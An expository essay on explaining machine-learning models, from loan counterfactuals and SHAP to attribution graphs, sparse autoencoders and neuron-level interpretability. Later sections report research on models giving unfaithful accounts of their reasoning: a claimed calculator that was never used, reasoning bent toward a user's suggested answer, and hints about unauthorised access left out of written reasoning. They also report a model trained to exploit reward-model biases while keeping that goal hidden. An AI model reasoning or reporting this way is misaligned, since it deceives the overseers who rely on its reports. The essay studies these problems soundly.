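A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000.

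To find a counterfactual, a program needs a target outcome, a list of inputs it may change and a way to compare the sizes of different changes. It then runs the model on altered applications and searches for the smallest change that produces that outcome.

The applicant in the SHAP example scored 0.90. Suppose the applicant earns £40,000 and the bank approves scores of 0.70 or above. Suppose also that when the bank lowers the income in steps of £1,000, the score first falls below 0.70 at £31,000. The applicant would then read: "We approved your loan. If your income had been £31,000 and your credit history the same, we would have refused it." SHAP's figures can't provide this explanation because the score of 0.50 based on credit history alone is an average over many possible incomes, which doesn't give the score at any one of them.

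A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the changed income and see whether the decision changes. But it gives no information about the inputs it leaves unchanged, and many other counterfactuals may be equally true. A refused applicant might have succeeded with a higher income, a smaller loan or two more years at the same address, and a bank that gives only one of these explanations can choose which. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several, since the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, especially if it involves something the person can't alter.

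Holding everything else constant can also be unrealistic. Someone who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with their current employer, which may lower their score. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing such inputs together.

### Heat maps that ignored the model

In 2018, heat maps were popular partly because they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

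In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until nothing it had learned was left. A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when this happens. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its heat maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

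Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" regardless of how the network chose that label.

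Other methods, including Integrated Gradients, had mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomized. The pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost immediately, but someone judging the maps by eye could have missed that change.

Guided Grad-CAM's failure is awkward because Selvaraju and colleagues designed it to show people more detail, and untrained users in their study had used it to pick the better of two networks. The added detail made the picture more persuasive, but it came from the part of the method that did not depend on the network's weights.

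Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network and still be inaccurate. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the tests that uses images combining several objects, and Guided Backpropagation passes it. The original results still show that Guided Backpropagation can produce a convincing map of a network that has learned nothing.

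### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

An explanation method may also need to work when the company being checked wants to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows a regulator will check it with one of these methods.

Slack and colleagues built models that made every decision purely on race or gender, then disguised them so that explanations from LIME and SHAP would point to something harmless. The disguise took advantage of the artificial examples that both methods feed to a model, which often look quite unlike real people. They tested it on data about defendants in Florida, crime rates in American communities, and German loan applicants.

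| Dataset | Basis of the decisions | Cases where LIME ranked a harmless input first | Cases where SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | Decisions unchanged by the disguise used against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Disguising the model from LIME changed none of its decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, and disguising the model from it changed up to a quarter of the decisions (last column), so the disguised model discriminated less consistently. Even so, a regulator relying on either method would usually have missed a model that based its decisions only on race or gender.

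Slack and colleagues built these models to deceive, so their experiment doesn't show how often honest companies' explanations are misleading. But such deception is a serious problem for any rule that rewards a company for submitting a reassuring chart. Researchers are still looking for defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator could also test for discrimination directly by comparing the model's decisions for real applicants from different groups.

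### When two methods disagree

Even honest users often get different answers from different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

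The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of top inputs that two explanations share. If LIME and SHAP share three of their top five inputs, their feature agreement is 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several types of model. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The sample was small, but the participants worked with such models professionally.

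The methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model's approval score rises with income up to £40,000 and then stays level. For an applicant earning £50,000, the gradient for income is zero, because earning slightly more or less would not change the score. SHAP gives income a positive score if most other applicants earn less than £40,000. Both results are correct, but the applicant can't tell from a chart labelled "importance of income" which one it shows.

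*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more, and letting developers choose how much agreement they want. This would spare users some confusion and might produce simpler models. But methods can agree and all be wrong, so a sponsor who paid for agreement could get explanations that are consistent but not faithful to the model.

### What feature attribution cannot reveal

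Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these problems have no general solution. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a comparison set. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and many users see these properties as a reason to trust the results.

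Suppose two models use income as their only input. Each gives an applicant who earns £40,000 a score of 0.70, and gives other applicants an average of 0.50. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.20, in both models. But around £40,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

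The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, as long as they are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Even moderately large neural networks are. Suppose someone tries to work out from the attributions alone whether more income would raise or lower the score. The theorem says:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the hardest model in which more income helps, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer for the hardest model in which more income hurts. Someone who is always right about models in which it helps must therefore be wrong every time about some models in which it hurts. Guessing without the attributions would do just as well.

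This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they changed individual inputs by up to a tenth of their range and recorded the effect on the output. They then checked if attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all.

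SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the models there were simpler and both methods focus on small changes. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, but those tests used single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about heat maps that highlight whole regions.

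Medical researchers have relied on the kind of inference the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results. A value near zero doesn't show this, because an input's effects can cancel out when averaged.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, to check whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows very quickly if many inputs have to change together. Running the model this many times is often practical for a few questions about a credit model, and a counterfactual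 explanation is essentially the result of such a search.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Banks retrain their models regularly, which creates a further difficulty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can simultaneously reflect the particular model, stay the same when developers retrain it, and put every input in order. They checked the proof with Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics.

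Income and the ratio of debt to income tend to move together, so a model can predict default about equally well by relying mainly on either. Random choices during training determine which one it uses. If one version relies on income and the next on the debt ratio, a ranking of the inputs by importance must either change between versions or be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two as tied.

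Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 versions of a model, averaging the SHAP scores and reporting ties where the inputs are interchangeable, which they say reduces reversals to below 1%. The averaged scores are useful for studying which inputs generally predict default, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision.

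The theorem is about global rankings, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole. Caraker and colleagues also suggest that the main reason in a lender's refusal notice could depend on chance in training. That is plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily make the notice false, because a faithful explanation should change if a retrained model relies on a different input. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist (SHAP has both), but this error doesn't affect their own proof.

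Earlier researchers mostly asked whether a method correctly described one fixed model. This paper also raises the question of which model to describe. As with Shanklin and colleagues' refusal notices, the answer depends on the purpose. A regulator looking for discrimination might want a result that holds across retrained versions of the model, while an applicant needs the reason that applied when the decision was made.

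### Rudin's case for simpler models

Rudin argues that developers should avoid these problems in high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, by building inherently interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the calculation itself.

She first argues that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Being able to understand the results helped far more, because it let her team find and correct errors in the data.

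She also argues that a separate explanation doesn't justify the trust people place in it. If it matches the original model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the reasons were right. Most models that predict reoffending, for example, use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanation that used race could predict the model's decisions fairly well while being wrong about how the model made them.

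Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and this model had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

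A defendant could check the three rules in a minute. Rudin reports that typing errors in the data COMPAS uses have sometimes affected bail decisions. A judge may also not realise that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and so may not know to consider it separately.

However, COMPAS is a better example of secrecy than of complexity. As Rudin says, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. Her broader claim rests more on other studies, which found that simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

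Rudin blames incentives for the popularity of opaque models. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but it would struggle to charge for a model made of three short rules. Interpretable models also take more expert time to build, and universities mostly train researchers in deep learning. The people who profit from a model are often not the people it affects, so the seller has little reason to spend the extra time.

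### The reply from images and language

The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that they often perform best on large modern datasets, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe deep learning as a trade of understandable parts for better results. They also report that an earlier heat-map method required developers to redesign the network, which raised its error rate in classifying images from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM avoided this increase by explaining the original network.

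The reply is strong for images. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values in which no single pixel means anything, unlike a loan application, which is a list of meaningful facts. The network has to learn useful features from the pixels, and these may not match any concept a doctor would recognise. The same is true of language, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

Rudin largely accepts this. She says that simple models perform about as well, except on images, speech and some language tasks. Even for images, she thinks developers may be able to build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. In 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes decision that needed a completely opaque model. That position is harder to maintain now that language models do so many kinds of work.

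Rudin's argument remains convincing for loans, bail and other decisions based on tabular data. A lender that chooses an opaque model should have to show that it is noticeably more accurate than a simple one. For images, explaining a complex model afterwards may be the only option, and it can be worth doing. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images, and she agrees that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A heat map suits this kind of fault because showing which part of the image the network used is enough to reveal it. It would help much less if the network used the right part of the lung but gave the wrong diagnosis.

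### Certifying models instead of explaining them

Some researchers now want to give up on explaining complex models to the public. They include Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, a large group from universities and companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM. Their paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations of large neural networks, when meant to build users' trust, are either too complicated for most people to follow or so simple that they omit or distort what the network does. They add that if a simple explanation matched the model completely, the model would not have been opaque in the first place.

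They also blame past funding, saying that a 2016 programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream while inherently interpretable designs became an afterthought. As evidence of harm, they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points.

Afroogh and colleagues propose four alternatives. Experts in each field would test AI systems and certify those that work. Researchers would develop a firmer theory of what people can learn from AI. Developers would adapt systems to particular groups of users, with experts as intermediaries. Specialists would continue to study models' internal workings without presenting their findings as explanations of the real world. Afroogh and colleagues compare certification with the approval of paracetamol, which doctors have used safely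 for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

A complete explanation of a network has to trade simplicity against truth, but a partial explanation can be both simple and true. For example, "You would have been refused at £31,000" leaves out nearly everything about a credit model but accurately describes what it would have done.

Certification would test a model's overall accuracy better than explanation would, and a funder could reward it without judging whether a chart is faithful. But it would do little for a refused applicant whose file contains a mistake, because she would still need to know which figure to check.

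## Showing what happens inside a language model

Scores for individual inputs work best when each input means something by itself and the model produces a single number, as in lending. Language models differ on both counts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heat map over the words would probably highlight "capital", "state" and "Dallas", which a reader could have guessed without it. The map could look the same whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised the sentence. A developer would want to know which, because a model that has memorised the sentence may fail when the prompt names a less famous city.

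Longer answers are even harder to explain. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes three pages of reasoning before its answer, a map for the answer may mostly highlight the last few sentences of that reasoning, which someone then has to explain.

### Neurons and features

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that its layers read and add to in turn. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's list separately. The units inside MLP layers are the neurons that researchers usually study. Each neuron computes a single number from the list, called its activation, multiplies its own fixed pattern of numbers by that activation, and adds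 the result to the list.

Researchers had been disappointed when they tried to explain language models by finding out what each neuron responds to, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). Such neurons are called polysemantic. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron is part of many patterns.

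A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those patterns, which researchers call features. It rewrites the activations for a token as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. In its basic form, training minimises:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*, where *x̂* = Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild it. Each *dᵢ* is the pattern for feature *i*, scaled to a length of 1, and *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is active, which can't be negative. The first part of the formula is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*. The second part penalises the use of features, and *λ* sets how heavily. (I leave out a constant that most versions add to *x̂*.)

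Suppose the activations of two neurons are 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with one feature per neuron, at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. A single feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds them exactly, at strength 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. If the two neurons often fire in that proportion when a text mentions Texas, training will therefore favour one feature for Texas.

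The autoencoder's features are unlabelled, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a label. Researchers can then test the label by activating the feature artificially. Anthropic found that this changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

### Making an attribution graph

A list of active features shows which concepts are present at one point in the calculation, but not how they lead to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace the connections for a single prompt.

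The first step is to train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts its output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each of the transcoder's features reads at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Training again balances error against a penalty for using features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

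For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy prompts, on which the original was over 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers then add a correction at each layer equal to the substitute's error there. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these changes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but it may reach that output in a different way.

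Next, a program calculates how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The strength of the link from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *aₛ* × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *aₛ* is the activation of the source and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the link has a strength of 2. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's incoming links add up to its total input, much as SHAP values add up to a score. The graph also includes the corrections as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no explanation.

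Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program removes features and links that have little influence on the output. At the default setting, the number of nodes falls to about a tenth, and the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55.

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined the three features into one box in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

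The last step is to test the diagram on the original model by suppressing or activating a group of features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. The paper's graph for the Dallas prompt has one route from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and another from the word "capital" to features that promote saying a capital city. The routes meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

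When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features that represented California, and used them to replace the "Texas" features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", which is strong evidence for the two-step account.

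In another case, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active after Haiku reached the end of a couplet's first line, "grab it", and before it had written any of the second. Changing those features at the line break altered the last word of the second line, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

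The test method guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and tests. The researchers hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct links. Ameisen and colleagues also usually chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence because the set-up doesn't guarantee them.

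### What a Neuronpedia user sees

Anyone can make a graph like this on Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the insides of open models. The user picks a model and types a prompt, and the site draws a graph with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and likely next tokens at the top. Each dot between them represents a feature that was active at the token below it, with later layers higher up.

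Clicking on a dot brings up its strongest links and a panel about the feature. The panel shows a label, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and passages that activate it, with the relevant words highlighted. For the Dallas prompt, a user might click on "Austin", follow its strongest link down to a "Texas" feature, and find passages about Texan cities and laws. They can then put dots that seem to belong together into named groups, which gradually turns a crowded picture into a diagram with a few boxes.

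Users who can program can compute the same kind of graph with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, which also lets them set features to any value and see how the output changes. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report in a joint review that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. By the time of the review, Neuronpedia's users had made over 7,000 graphs.

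A borrower who was refused a loan would learn little from such a page, because even pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and the labels need checking. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features for addition when they relied on example passages, although addition is simple enough to check every case. A user who relies on the labels alone may accept a plausible but untested explanation.

### What the graphs leave out

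Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and they say that even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Copying the attention patterns leaves a large gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, with 1945 as answer B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

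When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones a safety team most wants to understand. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can explain a model's response. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which familiar names switch off. To explain why Haiku made up a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive.

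The links that do appear in the graph can misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The correlation was 0.72, good but far from perfect. When they compared the substitute model with the original directly, the two responded similarly one layer after a change but diverged considerably over later layers.

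The substitute's design contributes to this. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept over several layers, as it may well do. The penalty for using features encourages this kind of simplification, so training partly rewards the substitute for being easy to read.

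A graph also explains only one prompt. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds in general. According to the joint review, other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers in a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Graphs of addition split this structure into many separate features, each covering particular combinations of numbers.

### What models write about their own reasoning

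Asking the model to explain itself takes much less work. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and it reads like the explanation that is hard to get from a graph.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can mislead. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route in the graph estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, with the tens digit unchanged. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Its training text contains many explanations of how people add, but presumably no descriptions of the model's own calculations.

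Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to compare three examples of Haiku's written reasoning with the calculations behind them. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily compute, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

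In the third case, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning changed to reach that answer. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion didn't change the result. The researchers knew roughly what they were looking for in each case, so the test was easier than an ordinary audit.

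In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how common the problem is, which three cases can't show. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

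| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned the hint when it came from unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The hints in the last column told the model that it had gained improper access to the answer, so a reader would particularly want to know about them. Both models usually left these hints out. R1 omitted them more often than it omitted other hints, and Claude omitted them less often.

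One reply is that the models could have answered these questions without writing anything. When a problem is too hard to solve in one go, a model has to write down its intermediate results, so its written reasoning should be more informative. This is a reasonable defence of monitoring written reasoning on difficult tasks, but it weakens as models do more of the work internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

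### Turning activations into words

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get plain language from the activations. The simplest are "lenses", which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines as anything that turns activations into output people can partly interpret, usually probabilities for different tokens. The original logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the final layer's activations into a next token. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the most probable token at a middle layer might be "Texas".

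Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a technique that finds the concepts a model is poised to put into words at any point. They used it to find reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output. They compare these concepts to the thoughts a person could report if asked, and distinguish them from a much larger amount of automatic processing. If they are right, the technique would leave much of the model's computation unexplained, though it might catch the deliberate reasoning that safety teams worry about most.

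Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt run a text through the model under study and save the activations from one layer. They insert these into a copy of the model, in place of the copy's own activations for part of its prompt, and add a question such as "What is the user's attitude?" They train the copy on many examples with known answers. A user can then ask the trained copy new questions.

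*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, extended this training to a wider range of tasks. One test was to extract a secret word from the activations of models that other researchers had trained to give clues about the word but never reveal it. Across four tasks of this sort, the best activation oracles did at least as well as earlier methods for examining a model's internals.

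The copy's answers are far easier to use than a graph, but the problem again is that they can sound plausible without being true. The copy is trained to produce correct-sounding sentences, and it may infer a likely answer from the general topic of the text instead of finding it in the activations. A borrower or a regulator couldn't tell which it had done. Secret-word tests are useful because the researchers know the right answer, but nobody has a known answer to check against when the question is about a newly trained model's real motives.

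### Simple methods that do as well

All these methods cost money, so a funder would want to know whether they beat cheaper ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that sparse autoencoders did not beat cheaper methods on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples.

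Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations. A program sets the weights using examples that people labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of prompt. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give this line of research lower priority.

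An autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds the activations, and its list of features may not include one that matches "harmful intent". A probe uses the full activations and learns the exact distinction in the labels. Sparse autoencoders can also find readable-looking features in networks whose weights are random, and the usual overall scores don't reliably separate these from features that reflect something the network has learned. The heat maps that barely changed when researchers randomised a network had a similar problem.

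The main reply is that probes and autoencoders have different purposes. A probe can only look for something a person has already thought of and labelled. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, writes with Lindsey and McGrath in the joint review that researchers can use autoencoders and attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, then test them with probes and interventions.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that another team had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. They found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 of their chat-style test prompts, but in only one of 100 when they removed the chat format. One of the biases favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the relevant features reduced the probability that the model would start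 such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the tools can explain such behaviour than that they would discover it.

The reply is convincing for exploration, but it concedes a lot. For detecting a known problem, which is often the purpose for a bank or a regulator, the simple probe should be the default, and a more elaborate method should have to outperform it before anyone pays extra. Anthropic's own team has become more practical. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly for a full account of models' mechanisms, built from interpretable components, but that over the past year it has turned towards monitoring for misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's words and investigating its causes.

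### The return to neurons

Researchers built autoencoders and transcoders because they thought individual neurons were unreadable. In 2026, several groups challenged that assumption. If they are right, much of the extra machinery, along with the errors it introduces, may be unnecessary. According to the joint review, training a substitute on a billion tokens also requires storing more than 130 terabytes of activations, even for a model with only about a billion weights.

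In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had found that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they had compared transcoder features with the most active neurons, and a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Arora and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output.

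The argument reached a wider audience in October 2026, when Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

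Cammarata thinks he and others misread the early evidence. He helped find the original example of superposition, in which a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the model was storing the feature there for later layers to retrieve, but he now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version's last layer, 99–100% of neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original's.

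Cammarata explains many of the remaining odd cases by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things. The explanation is sensible, but it also gives researchers more freedom to find a connection between any two things a neuron responds to. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes, and he describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

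In November, his colleagues at Goodfire published firmer tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron, then asked another model to predict from the description whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

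That comparison is an easy test, because a random passage seldom resembles one that activates the neuron. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague or invented description couldn't have done this, so the test is a better measure of faithfulness than a reader's opinion of the description.

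Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's calculation as well as what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a Llama neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper, although its activations alone make it look polysemantic, meaning that it represents unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to that fact.

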